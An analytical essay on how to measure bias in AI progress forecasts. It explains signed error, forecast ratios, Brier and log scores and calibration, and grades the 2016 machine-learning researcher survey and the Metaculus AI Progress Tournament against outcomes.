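# How accurate are the AI safety community's predictions? Bias by horizon and by source

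## What counts as a biased forecast, and how to test for it

A forecast about artificial intelligence (AI) is a claim about what AI systems will be able to do, or how they will affect the world, by a given date. People who worry about severe harm from advanced AI have made thousands of forecasts, including some about scores on technical tests and some about the revenue of AI companies. The best known are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or beats people at nearly all cognitive work, though forecasters define it differently. Many of the dates have now passed, so we can compare those forecasts with what happened.

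Forecasts are biased when their errors fall mostly on one side. A single miss is weak evidence of bias, because good forecasters miss often. A thermometer that always reads two degrees low is biased, and its owner can correct for it. Whether the AI safety community's forecasts are biased, and in which direction, matters to anyone who uses them to set policy or spend money.

### The dispute over the record

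In 2015 the journalist Dylan Matthews attended a conference of effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good with limited money and time, and came away afraid that speculation about AI was distracting it from poverty and animal welfare. He took that back in *The AI people have been right a lot* (Matthews 2026). People at the conference had been open to the idea that AI would improve quickly and matter enormously, before there was an OpenAI or a transformer, the design on which today's language models run. Most computer scientists had not foreseen the success of deep learning, and insurers and banks were making no preparations. Matthews also points to shorter-range forecasts. At the end of 2024, Ajeya Cotra and Peter Wildeford, who both came from this community, made predictions for 2025 that Matthews calls very accurate; their main error was to greatly underestimate how much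 AI companies would earn. Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that AI infrastructure would draw $520 billion of investment in 2026, and the total was heading for $650 to $700 billion when Matthews wrote.

Todd (2026) argues in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that nearly everybody expected too little progress over the 18 months to October 2026. By Todd's tally, the general public and superforecasters (people with top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics) underestimated progress the most, and only the heads of AI companies overestimated it, by a small amount.

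Critics reply that the community exaggerates how fast AI will advance. In March 2026 the writer Casey Mock called its predictions "nearly without exception, wrong", and Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of large language models, quotes him with approval in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*. Marcus argues that warnings of imminent AGI gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that the technology was vital to the nation. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, adds that people in the industry have warned for years about lost jobs and loss of control, and that none of it has happened. Forecasters may also remember their own records selectively. The engineer Dan Luu, who reviewed the old predictions of well-known futurists in 2022, noticed that the poor predictors tended to pick out a few hits, or things that sounded vaguely like hits, and use them to promote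 their next predictions.

The two camps rarely discuss the same forecasts. Matthews praises a broad judgement about AI's importance, along with some one-year predictions. Mock mainly criticizes the community's political expectation that officials would respond sensibly to careful arguments. Marcus objects to forecasts, current in mid-2025, that AGI was two to three years away, and nobody can settle those before mid-2027. Jones objects to an Anthropic researcher's estimate of a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within about ten years. That estimate leaves a 90% chance that this doesn't happen, so a few years without such a catastrophe are only weak evidence against it. Progress on the dispute requires resolved forecasts, meaning those with a known outcome under criteria that someone fixed in advance or that the grader states openly.

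### Who the forecasters are

The AI safety community consists of researchers, forecasters and writers who consider severe harm from advanced AI a serious possibility and who work on that risk or follow it closely. It has no formal membership, and its members disagree widely about how large the risk is.

Most AI forecasts come from labs, academics or forecasters. Labs are the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and their leaders make predictions in essays and interviews. Academics publish research on machine learning and neighbouring subjects. They usually answer surveys as domain experts, which means that the organisers want their knowledge of the subject and don't ask for a forecasting record. Forecasters, including superforecasters, answer questions about what will happen by a given date, on public platforms or in tournaments.

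The safety community spans all of these. New Savanna's *The unexpected consequences of Doomer propaganda* (2026) quotes Mock calling it "the world that produced Anthropic". In 2015, Matthews met Chris Olah, then at Google and later a co-founder of Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, then a doctoral student in philosophy and now responsible for the personality of Anthropic's model Claude. Matthews is not a detached judge either, having since gone to work for the funder once called Open Philanthropy. Matthews had profiled the funder before the conference, and the profile mentioned worries about AI.

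Forecasting surveys show the same mixture. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes the 421 people who answered a survey by the AI Digest, a publication that explains AI trends. Nearly three quarters reported professional or academic experience in AI, mostly five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, and three quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI calls this profile fairly common in the safety community. Cotra finished third in the survey and Wildeford fourteenth.

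A comparison of "the safety community" with "the forecasters" or "the labs" will count some people on both sides, so it helps to record the role in which a person made a forecast separately from whether that person belongs to the community.

### Signed error and the forecast ratio

The simplest measure of a lean is the signed error:

signed error = forecast − outcome

A negative error means that the forecaster underestimated progress. If a forecaster expects a top score of 60% on a test and the best model reaches 72%, the error is 60 − 72 = −12 percentage points. For dates, the error is the actual year minus the forecast year, because a forecaster who underestimates progress names a year that is too late. If the forecast was 2035 and the event happened in 2030, the error is 2030 − 2035 = −5 years.

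Bias is the average signed error over many resolved forecasts, and it differs from inaccuracy. Suppose Ana's errors on four questions are −10, +10, −10 and +10 points, and Ben's are −4 every time. Ben is more accurate, because he misses by 4 points each time and Ana misses by 10. But Ana's errors average zero, so she is unbiased and no fixed adjustment would improve her forecasts. Ben's errors average −4, so he is biased, and a reader who knows this can correct his next forecast by adding 4 points.

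Signed errors in points, years and dollars do not add up to anything, so comparison across questions needs a common scale. The forecast ratio supplies one:

forecast ratio = change forecast ÷ change that occurred

If a score starts at 20%, the forecast is 50% and the outcome is 60%, then the predicted gain is 30 points and the actual gain is 40, a ratio of 30 ÷ 40 = 0.75. A ratio below 1 means the forecaster underestimated progress.

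The ratio uses logarithms for quantities that grow by multiples. For example, a company might have revenue of $5 billion, a forecast of $20 billion and an outcome of $40 billion. In dollars, the ratio is 15 ÷ 35, or 0.43, which makes the forecast look very poor. In doublings, the forecast was two and the outcome was three, so the ratio is 0.67. Logarithms also suit the METR time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate such as 50% or 80%. The evaluation group METR tracks it in doublings.

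Changes in test scores are awkward to measure because low scores are best compared by ratio, but no score can exceed 100%. Todd admits to overlooking in early forecasts that, on a steady logarithmic trend, a rise from 2% to 4% is the same size as one from 10% to 20%, not one from 10% to 12%. Log odds, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)), account for both the ratios and the limit. In log odds, the rise from 2% to 4% is 0.71, the rise from 10% to 20% is 0.81, and the rise from 10% to 12% is only 0.20.

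How a grader combines ratios also matters. Ratios of 0.5 and 2 are equal and opposite errors, so they should average to 1. Their geometric mean is 1, but their ordinary average is 1.25. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) invert the ratio to check their own published scenario. Their "pace of progress" divides what happened by what they predicted, so 0.5 means reality moved half as fast as the scenario. They got 58% to 66% when they combined results by category and 75% to 84% when they combined individual predictions. The gap comes entirely from the method of combining, though their reasons for preferring the lower figures may be sound.

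Scenarios are also hard to grade because their writers usually describe the single most likely course of events (the mode), while most surveys ask for the median, the date an event is equally likely to fall before or after. For example, a forecaster might give an event a 25% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in each of the next three years, and 30% after that. The mode is 2027 and the median is 2029. If the event comes in 2029, a grader who looks only at the mode will judge the forecast two years too early, although the median was exactly right. Todd makes this point about *AI 2027*, whose mode is earlier than its median.

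### Scoring probabilities

Many forecasts are probabilities. The first test for these is calibration, or how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If someone gives each of ten events a 70% chance, about seven should happen.

Checking calibration distinguishes bias from overconfidence. Suppose there are twenty yes-or-no questions, all worded so that "yes" means faster progress. One forecaster gives ten of them a 30% chance and the other ten a 70% chance, and so expects ten events to happen. If five of the 30% events and nine of the 70% events happen, the forecaster was too low at both levels, which is bias. Suppose instead that a second forecaster gives probabilities of 10% and 90%, and that three of the 10% events and seven of the 90% events happen. The total is ten, as expected, so this forecaster was not biased but was overconfident, because the probabilities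 were too extreme.

The usual overall mark is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between the probability and the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − o)²

where p is the probability, o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and n is the number of questions. Lower is better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. Suppose seven of ten events happen. A forecaster who gave each of them 70% gets 0.21. One who gave each of them 90% gets 0.25, no better than the coin-flipper, despite being on the right side of 50% seven times out of ten.

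The log score is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened, and again lower is better. On the same ten events, the 70% forecaster averages 0.61, the coin-flipper 0.69 and the 90% forecaster 0.76. The order has changed because the log score penalizes confident misses more heavily. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that fails to happen scores 0.98 under the Brier score, where the maximum for a single question is 1. The same miss scores 4.6 under the log score, and a forecast of 100% that fails scores infinity.

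Both scores measure the size of a forecaster's error but not its direction, so a poor score is not evidence of hype or of excessive caution. Under the Brier rule, for example, a forecaster who gives 30% to an advance that arrives receives the same penalty, 0.49, as one who gives 70% to an advance that does not.

When forecasters give a whole distribution, with low, middle and high estimates, the grader can use a better check: finding the percentile of the distribution at which each outcome fell. (Statisticians call this the probability integral transform.) For example, if a forecaster gave a 90% chance that a score would end up below 80%, and it ended at exactly 80%, the outcome fell at the 90th percentile. Over many questions, a well-calibrated forecaster's percentiles should spread evenly from 0 to 100. The table shows invented counts for twenty questions on which a higher outcome means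 more progress.

| Lowest quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter | Top quarter | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | Well calibrated |
| 1 | 2 | 5 | 12 | Biased: progress underestimated |
| 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 | Overconfident: distributions too narrow |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | Underconfident: distributions too wide |

Counts vary by chance, so it would not be unusual for seven of twenty outcomes to fall in one quarter of the forecast distributions, where five are expected. Many surveys publish only a median, and for these the only check is whether about half the outcomes land above it. Successive revisions of a forecast can also show bias, if each change helps to predict the next.

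### Why a baseline is necessary

Checking whether forecasters got the direction of change right is not a useful test for most questions about AI capability. These questions usually ask for the best score that any model will have reached by a certain date on a benchmark, a fixed set of problems that developers use to compare models. That score cannot fall, so anyone would forecast a rise. The AI Digest survey covered five benchmarks, and the median forecast for each was above the starting score.

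Directional accuracy is meaningful only against a baseline that the result could land above or below, and the natural choice is the existing trend. Suppose a score has climbed by 20 points a year and now stands at 40%, so the trend points to 60% next year. One forecaster says 58%, another says 80%, and the result is 65%. The forecaster who said 80% was right that progress would beat the trend, but had the larger error, 15 points against 7. A grader should report both directional accuracy and signed error because they measure different things.

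Choosing which trend to compare a forecast against takes judgement. In early 2025, as Todd recalls, it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would continue or fade, and Todd's own forecasts often fell about halfway between the two paths. Progress then continued at the faster rate, so those forecasts were right to predict a speed-up relative to the older, slower trend but wrong to predict a slowdown relative to the faster one. A grader who chooses the baseline after seeing the result can therefore reach either verdict.

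The starting value also needs to be chosen carefully, because it changes the forecast ratio. On SWE-Bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, the top score was 55% when the AI Digest survey opened and about 72% once results for OpenAI's o3 model came out. The median forecast was 88% and the outcome was 81%, so the forecast ratio is about 1.3 if we start from 55% and 1.8 if we start from 72%.

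### Twenty questions, one surprise

Most tests of bias assume that each question is a fresh trial, which questions about one technology are not. If developers discover a better training method, scores in mathematics, programming and computer use may all jump in the same year, and every forecast from before the discovery will miss low. Epoch AI finds that scores on the five survey benchmarks go up and down together across models, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. If twenty median forecasts were independent, all of them would prove too low about once in a million tries. If a single common factor drives them, it happens about half the time. A rough correction is

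effective sample = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

where ρ is the average correlation between the errors. Twenty questions with a correlation of 0.5 carry about as much information as two independent ones, and even a correlation of 0.2 leaves only about four.

Long-range models have a similar weakness, since an error in a single input can change the whole result. A comment on the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective on the "bio anchors" approach, which Cotra used to estimate when transformative AI would arrive. Cotra and the researcher Tom Davidson came close on how much companies would spend and on the price of computation. They were badly wrong about algorithmic progress, which was 200% a year, and that error shifts every date that depends on the rate.

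Evidence of a lasting bias has to come from different years and different kinds of outcome, so adding respondents to one survey is not enough. The AI Digest survey's 421 responses give a good idea of what its readers expected, but all their forecasts were for a single year, 2025.

### Which predictions get graded, and by whom

All these measures require a fair sample of forecasts, which public lists of AI predictions rarely provide. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is meant to log the "loudest" claims, and by September 2026 it listed one hit among five settled forecasts. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026) includes only failed and open predictions, so its hit rate is zero by design. The State of AI Report, an annual review that ends with predictions for the next year, has a page of "The Calls We Got Right". Even if every entry on these three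 lists is fair, the way the entries were selected makes the lists unusable for measuring bias.

The loudest AI sceptics also tend to hold extreme views. In *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*, Luu checks the predictions of Zitron, a widely cited sceptic who called Meta a dying company in November 2024. Meta's revenue grew by 22% the following year. Luu quotes the programmer Michał Zalewski, who attributes popular followings to strong positions that leave no room for doubt. If he is right, the predictions people remember will be more extreme than those a typical member of either camp would make.

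Ben Garfinkel's *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* collects bad predictions by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who, along with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, did most to popularise the idea of AI catastrophe. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected transformative nanotechnology by 2010 at the latest, and in 2001 he expected a small team to build a greater-than-human AI, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel calls the examples "cherry-picked" and says that a fuller survey would look better. A commenter on the LessWrong link-post reasonably asked why Garfinkel had not done the fuller survey. The examples show that one influential person made confident and badly mistaken forecasts, which is what Garfinkel needed to argue against deferring to Yudkowsky. But we can't use them to estimate an error rate for Yudkowsky, let alone for a community.

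Vague wording lets graders reach opposite verdicts on the same statement. In 2008 Yudkowsky debated the economist Robin Hanson about whether a small team with little computing power might suddenly produce an AI that outgrew everyone else. Garfinkel thinks events have favoured Hanson, who put more weight on computing power and data. Yudkowsky says that he did better. They were arguing about the general shape of progress, which no existing scoring rule can settle. Graders sometimes make a vague forecast precise themselves. In 2016 the computer scientist Andrew Ng said that AI could probably automate any mental task that takes a person under a second, "either now or in the near future". The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions gives this a five-year deadline and marks it false.

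People grade their own predictions generously, and the futurist Ray Kurzweil is the standard example. Kurzweil counted 102 of his 108 predictions for 2009 as correct, or 127 of 147 on another count. For *Assessing Kurzweil*, Stuart Armstrong asked volunteers to judge 172 statements from Kurzweil's 1999 book. Nine volunteers chose true or weakly true in 42% of their verdicts, and a separate group did so in 30%. Dan Luu graded a different list, for which Kurzweil's admirers claimed 86% accuracy, and arrived at 7%. Outside graders are clearly harsher, but they also disagree with one another, and *Dan Luu on futurist predictions* disputes some of Luu's marks.

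Part of the disagreement comes from how graders divide a text into predictions. One passage in Kurzweil's book says that intelligent roads are in use for long-distance travel, but that local roads are still mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first claim false and the second true, which gives one failed prediction a score of 50%. Forecasters can raise their hit rate as much as they like by adding safe statements like the one about local roads.

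Many recent gradings of AI forecasts are also self-assessments. Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own scenario, Todd graded his own forecasts, and Epoch AI wrote up the AI Digest survey together with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. This is less worrying when the criteria were public beforehand and the outcome is a number anyone can look up, such as a benchmark score, than when someone has to decide whether events were close enough to a qualitative claim.

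The best protection against selection bias is to include every prediction in a body of work. For *The track record of futurists seems fine*, Holden Karnofsky had the research firm Arb extract every prediction it could find in 475 files, about a third of the non-fiction of the science-fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Arb's scorers marked each prediction correct, incorrect or ambiguous, and rated its difficulty. According to Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, the difficulty rating was their guess at how far the prediction departed from conventional wisdom at the time, so a remark about ordinary local roads would be rated as easy. Karnofsky did not ask Arb to record how confident the writers had been, so the results give a hit rate on hard questions but no measure of calibration.

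## Machine-learning researchers: the 2016 survey ten years on

In May and June 2016, several hundred machine-learning researchers forecast when AI would be able to do 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. For 28 of the tasks, their median date was ten years away or less, and those dates have now passed. The survey is one of the largest sets of AI forecasts looking that far ahead that can now be checked, and it predates modern language models.

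### Who answered, and what they forecast

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, ran the survey with colleagues at Oxford and Yale. They contacted 1,634 researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports that 82% of respondents worked in academia and 21% in industry, with a few in both. The organisers were part of the safety community, but they chose people for their publications and didn't mention the survey's subject in the invitation, so the forecasts come from experts in the field generally rather than from people who worry about AI.

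Each respondent saw four randomly chosen tasks, so only 24 to 52 people answered for any one task. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives the full wording of the questions, which came in two versions. Half of the respondents estimated in how many years a task would have a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated how likely the task was to be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. For folding laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker, the median answers were 2, 5.5 and 10 years in the first version and 55%, 95% and 99% in the second.

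The survey counted a task as "feasible" if one of the best-funded labs could do it within a year, whether or not any lab wanted to. Graders can't observe that directly, so they have to look for public demonstrations, which may come years later or never. For example, researchers expected AI to beat the best human players of the video game Angry Birds within four years, but *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) notes that academic labs, which usually have less computing power, have won the annual competition between AI systems in most years. A large company might have beaten the human players if it had tried, although the competition's organisers doubted it. Grading by public demonstrations will therefore make the researchers look somewhat more optimistic than they were.

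### Levermore's score in 2023

Levermore (2023), then at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, graded all 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey. To allow for the year built into "feasible", he compared his verdicts with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that 10 tasks had been publicly achieved, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 15. The researchers' forecasts implied about 9, and had a Brier score of 0.21.

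Levermore also tested whether the researchers would have done better if they had been more or less optimistic across the board.

| Change to every forecast date | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 0.27 |
| 1.2 times as long | 0.25 |
| No change | 0.21 |
| 1.2 times sooner | 0.24 |
| 1.5 times sooner | 0.29 |

Both directions made the score worse, as we would expect if the forecasts had no overall bias. The first version of the post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore 2023), gave a score of 0.19, which Levermore raised after changing his mind about two tasks, playing StarCraft and explaining moves in a game.

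Levermore describes his method as quick. He used only the year question, and he rounded each forecast down to the probability at the last of its three dates that had passed. For writing simple Python code, for example, the researchers gave 10% at three years and 50% at ten. A straight line between those points gives 24% at five and a half years, but Levermore counted the forecast as 10%. Where the 10% date was still in the future, he rounded up to 10%. This left 24 tasks at 10%, seven at 50% and one at 90%. AI had achieved six of the 24 tasks at 10%, and those six account for about 70% of the total penalty.

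This rounding matters little, though Levermore thought it treated the researchers unfairly. If we draw straight lines between the three points instead, the expected number of successes is still about 9 and the Brier score is 0.22. The researchers' score improves on tasks like Python but worsens on tasks like Angry Birds, where their forecast rises from 50% to 80% but AI did not achieve the task.

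Rounding is a bigger problem for the comparison with earlier and later dates. Four tasks had a 50% date of exactly five years, just inside the cut-off. Multiplying every date by 1.2 moves those four to six years, and their probability drops straight from 50% to 10%. The whole comparison depends on a few such jumps, so it is weak evidence that the researchers had the pace right.

The researchers' score of 0.21 is the same as that of someone who knew only that 10 of the 32 tasks would happen and gave each a 31% chance. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, got 0.31, and concluded that the researchers had some idea of which areas would move fastest. But averaged over all possible shuffles, his rounded forecasts score 0.27, so the advantage of the real forecasts over shuffled ones is smaller than his single shuffle suggests.

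The researchers got the total about right because large errors cancelled out. The table uses Levermore's verdicts and straight-line forecasts for his cut-off date.

| Type of task | Tasks | Expected | Achieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions, coding, essays, explaining moves | 7 | 2.2 | 6 |
| Playing games | 7 | 3.3 | 1 |
| Physical tasks | 3 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Everything else | 15 | 2.9 | 3 |

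AI improved at text and code much faster than the researchers expected, and at games much more slowly. Three physical tasks are too few to say much about robots.

The date of grading also affected the result. Zhang and colleagues checked a similar set of the 2016 forecasts in January 2022 and counted two successes, where the surveyed researchers had expected 3.9, a gap well within chance. A year later the count was slightly above expectations. In between, OpenAI had released ChatGPT, which by one count achieved five of the tasks on its own, enough to account for the change from below expectations to above.

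### Asking for a year or for a probability

The two versions of the question should produce the same forecasts. People who think a task has a 50% chance of being feasible in ten years should say "ten years" when asked when the chance will reach 50%, and "50%" when asked for the chance within ten years. AI Impacts reported that asking for the probability consistently produced later forecasts. Levermore checked ten tasks and disagreed that the effect was consistent.

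For fifteen tasks, the median answer to the year question was exactly ten years, so the answers to the two questions can be compared directly. On seven of these tasks, respondents who got the probability question gave less than 50% for ten years, which means they expected slower progress. They gave exactly 50% on five tasks and more than 50% on three. For instance, they gave 27.5% for a top-40 song and 60% for a convincing imitation of a Taylor Swift song.

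The gap is wider for tasks that seemed close. Researchers asked the year question gave telephone banking a 90% chance of being feasible within ten years, while those asked the probability question gave it 40%. Adding up the median probabilities for all 32 tasks gives an expected total of about 18 feasible by mid-2026 from the year question and about 13 from the probability question.

Nobody knows which version produces better forecasts, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two. They also fitted a curve to each person's three answers and took the mean of the curves. With this method, only 20 of the 32 tasks had a median within ten years, compared with 28 for the plain medians that Levermore used. Other methods can give very different dates. For playing all Atari games better than professional testers, the plain median is 2026 and the averaged curves give early 2025, but Zhang and colleagues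 combined the same 2016 answers in a third way and got late 2033. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* rates the choice between medians and means as having a high impact on the combined forecast, with very low confidence that medians are an improvement.

Wording had an even larger effect on the most general questions. The researchers put a 50% chance on machines doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people within 45 years, but for every *occupation* the figure was 122 years. The questions are so similar that the 77-year gap probably means many respondents were making up an answer on the spot.

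### The tasks in December 2026

In *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023), the essayist Scott Alexander gave a year for each task he judged achieved. He agreed with Levermore on the ten successes and added the high-school essay. The next table combines his dates with the medians from the year question, counted from 2016. As before, a negative error means the researchers underestimated progress.

| Task | Median date | Achieved | Error in years |
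|---|---|---|---|
| Win at poker | 2019 | 2019 | 0 |
| Group images of unfamiliar objects | 2020.5 | 2021 | +0.5 |
| Learn to sort very long lists | 2021 | 2022 (disputed) | +1 |
| Answer simple factual questions | 2021 | 2022 | +1 |
| Write a good high-school essay | 2023 | 2023 (disputed) | 0 |
| Show a filmed scene from a new angle | 2026 | 2021 | −5 |
| Write simple Python code | 2026 | 2021 (disputed) | −5 |
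| Transcribe accented speech in noise | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Answer open-ended factual questions | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Answer questions with no settled answer | 2026 | 2022 | −4 |
| Explain moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2022 (disputed) | −4 |
| Beat testers at all Atari games | 2026 | 2020 (disputed) | −6 |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2051 | By 2026 (inferred) | −25 or more |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2066 | By 2026 (disputed) | −40 or more |
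| Beat the best at Angry Birds | 2020 | Not by early 2023 | +3 or more |
| Beat the best at StarCraft 2 | 2021 | Not by early 2023 (disputed) | +2 or more |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2021 | Not by early 2023 | +2 or more |
| Fold laundry | 2021.5 | Not by early 2023 | +1.5 or more |
| Handle telephone banking | 2022 | Not by early 2023 | +1 or more |

The largest errors by far were in mathematics. The researchers' median forecast was 35 years for AI to match the best entrants in the Putnam, an undergraduate contest with very hard problems that have known solutions, and 50 years for it to routinely prove publishable theorems. By late 2026, AI had solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A lab with such a system could surely produce a winning Putnam entrant, so the task is feasible under the survey's definition, regardless of any particular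 contest result. Whether AI can do the theorem task is more debatable, because it must work "routinely and autonomously" and come up with the theorems itself. Even if AI takes a few more years to meet that standard, the forecast will be off by several decades.

Most of the other disputes are about wording. In the Python task, the system is supposed to get only a definition of a sorted list and some examples of lists being sorted, but language models are trained on a great deal of public code, including sorting programs. Levermore and Alexander both accept the models as having done the task anyway, which is reasonable if the condition applies to what the user supplies. For the essay task, Levermore wanted evidence of high marks and had not found enough by February 2023.

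The disagreement over games is about how good "the best" has to be. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top 0.15% of players on StarCraft's European server but did not beat the very best. DeepMind's Agent57 passed the standard human benchmark on Atari games in March 2020. Zhang and colleagues count that as a success, while Levermore and Alexander do not.

The eleven tasks that Alexander dated came 2.1 years early on average, but this average is not a fair measure of the researchers' bias. The list was made in 2023, so a task with a median date of 2026 could only be on it if it arrived early. The five overdue tasks at the bottom of the table have no completion date yet, and including them would pull the average the other way.

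Counting the tasks feasible at the ten-year mark avoids this problem. Alexander's eleven and the two mathematical tasks make 13. The mathematical tasks count as feasible by mid-2026 because labs could do them within the following year. Researchers who answered the probability question expected 13, so that half of the sample was too pessimistic about the total if even one more task has become feasible since early 2023. The half who answered the year question were too pessimistic only if the total exceeds 18, which would take at least six more tasks.

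The candidates include the six game, laundry and banking tasks that remain in doubt in the table, and 13 tasks that had median dates of 2023 or later and that neither grader had accepted by early 2023. Some of the 13, such as translating as well as an untrained bilingual person or reading aloud like a voice actor, have probably been feasible for some time. Others, such as assembling any Lego set or outrunning the fastest people over five kilometres with a two-legged robot, depend on hardware as well as software. A final count near 18 is plausible, and would mean that the year question gave about the right total while the probability question gave too low a total.

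Neither total would make the individual forecasts accurate. The 2016 group's date of exactly 2023 for the high-school essay, which Alexander admired, comes only from the question that asked for a year. The averaged curves put the essay in early 2026, and people who were asked for a probability gave it only a 25% chance by then.

### How later surveys moved the dates

In late 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked a new group of researchers about 18 of the tasks from the 2016 survey. The median date had moved earlier for 13 of them, including by 29 years for the Putnam, 25 years for writing a bestselling novel and 12 years for proving theorems. The true shift was probably larger, because they asked when a task would be "achieved and made public", which is stricter than asking when it would be feasible. However, 41 people answered about tasks in both surveys and their forecasts did not change significantly,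 so the shift may partly reflect who happened to reply.

AI Impacts repeated its survey in the summer of 2022, with the same tasks and wording. Alexander found the results so poor that they made him doubt the first survey's success. The list still included tasks that AI had arguably done already. An AI called Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected AI to win at poker in 2027. The median forecast for grouping images and for writing Python code was 2025, though Alexander dates both achievements to 2021.

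Alexander points out that ChatGPT came out about three months after the survey closed and achieved five tasks that were still open when the researchers answered. Their median forecasts for those five were between four and ten years. This is a good reply to the suggestion that the researchers assumed nobody would ask about a task that was already done, and so read the question as something harder. There was also almost no correlation between the order in which they expected AI to do the tasks and the order in which it did them.

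Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds suitably hard or easy, whatever the current date. The extreme case is Platt's law, named after Charles Platt, who observed that forecasts of transformative AI always seem to be about 30 years away. Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' dates moved later by a median of three years. Every date would have moved six years later if they had followed this rule completely, and none would have moved if they had learned nothing new and stuck to their dates.

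Moving a forecast date back as time passes can be reasonable. Suppose a task has the same chance of being solved every year, and the median wait is ten years. If six years pass without a solution, the median wait is still ten years, so a sensible forecaster should make the date six years later. The drift in the 2022 survey is therefore weak evidence of careless answers. The dates for finished tasks are much stronger evidence, because no theory of waiting times justifies a forecast of 2027 for something that happened in 2019.

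The 2022 group also did better where the 2016 forecasts were worst. Its median for the Putnam was 2027, 24 years earlier than the 2016 group's, and its median for theorems was 2037, 29 years earlier. Alexander treats these two revisions, the largest in the survey, as outliers that distort the average shift, but both were in the right direction.

AI Impacts ran the survey again in October 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and 2,778 researchers took part. About 250 people answered for each task, several times as many as in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that dates for 21 of the 32 original tasks moved earlier and 11 moved later, with an average change of one year earlier. Respondents' date for human-level AI moved 13 years earlier. A fourth survey followed in 2024, and Grace described its results as "coming soon"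 in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods.

Even after ChatGPT's release, the researchers expected mathematics to take a long time. The 2023 survey added the task of solving a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, without human help. Respondents expected this to take 27 years, longer than any other task on the list and five years longer than proving publishable theorems. By 2026, AI was solving famous open problems, though graders may still disagree about how much help it had.

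## Metaculus: AI questions resolved by 2023

The researchers in the 2016 survey answered once and got no reward for accuracy. On Metaculus, a public forecasting website, people can revise a forecast until its question closes, and the site scores them once the outcome is known. Published analyses of its AI questions from 2021 and 2023 seem to disagree about whether the forecasters expected too much progress, too little, or about the right amount. Much of the disagreement arises because the analysts counted different kinds of questions.

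### How the site collects and combines forecasts

Metaculus users probably include many people from the AI safety community. Anthony Aguirre, one of the site's two founders, also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on the safety of AI and other technologies, and the site lists AI and effective altruism among its main subjects. But anyone can join and make forecasts, and a Metaculus forecast combines the answers of everyone who responds, so we can't treat it as the safety community's view. Metaculus' *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI* reports over 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions across the platform.

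Each user gives a probability for a yes-or-no question, or a probability distribution for a question about a number or a date, such as when a company will announce the first general AI system. Administrators decide the outcome using criteria written in advance, and they cancel a question if the facts or the wording turn out to be too unclear.

The site's main forecast, the Community Prediction, is the median of users' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. Metaculus hides it when a question opens so that the first few forecasts don't influence later ones.

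Until November 2024 the site also calculated a Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good track records and then "extremised" the result by moving probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. This makes forecasts more accurate if the crowd is too cautious, but less accurate if it is already too confident.

### A tournament with opposite errors

In 2019 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which funds work on AI risk, commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI progress. Metaculus ran them as a tournament with prize money. By June 2023, 69 of the questions had clear outcomes, and *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) checked the Metaculus Prediction for each as it stood when forecasting closed. Between 25 and 100 people had answered each question.

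Prieto tested for bias by finding the percentile at which each outcome fell. He reversed the scale for questions where a lower number meant faster progress, so a high percentile always means forecasters underestimated progress. The table counts the outcomes by type of question.

| Type of question | Questions | Lowest quarter | Middle half | Top quarter | Average percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
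| Benchmark scores | 32 | 5 | 11 | 16 | 63 |
| Number of publications | 17 | 10 | 7 | 0 | 23 |
| Computing power and prices | 10 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 24 |
| Economic indicators | 10 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 37 |
| All | 69 | 24 | 29 | 16 | 44 |

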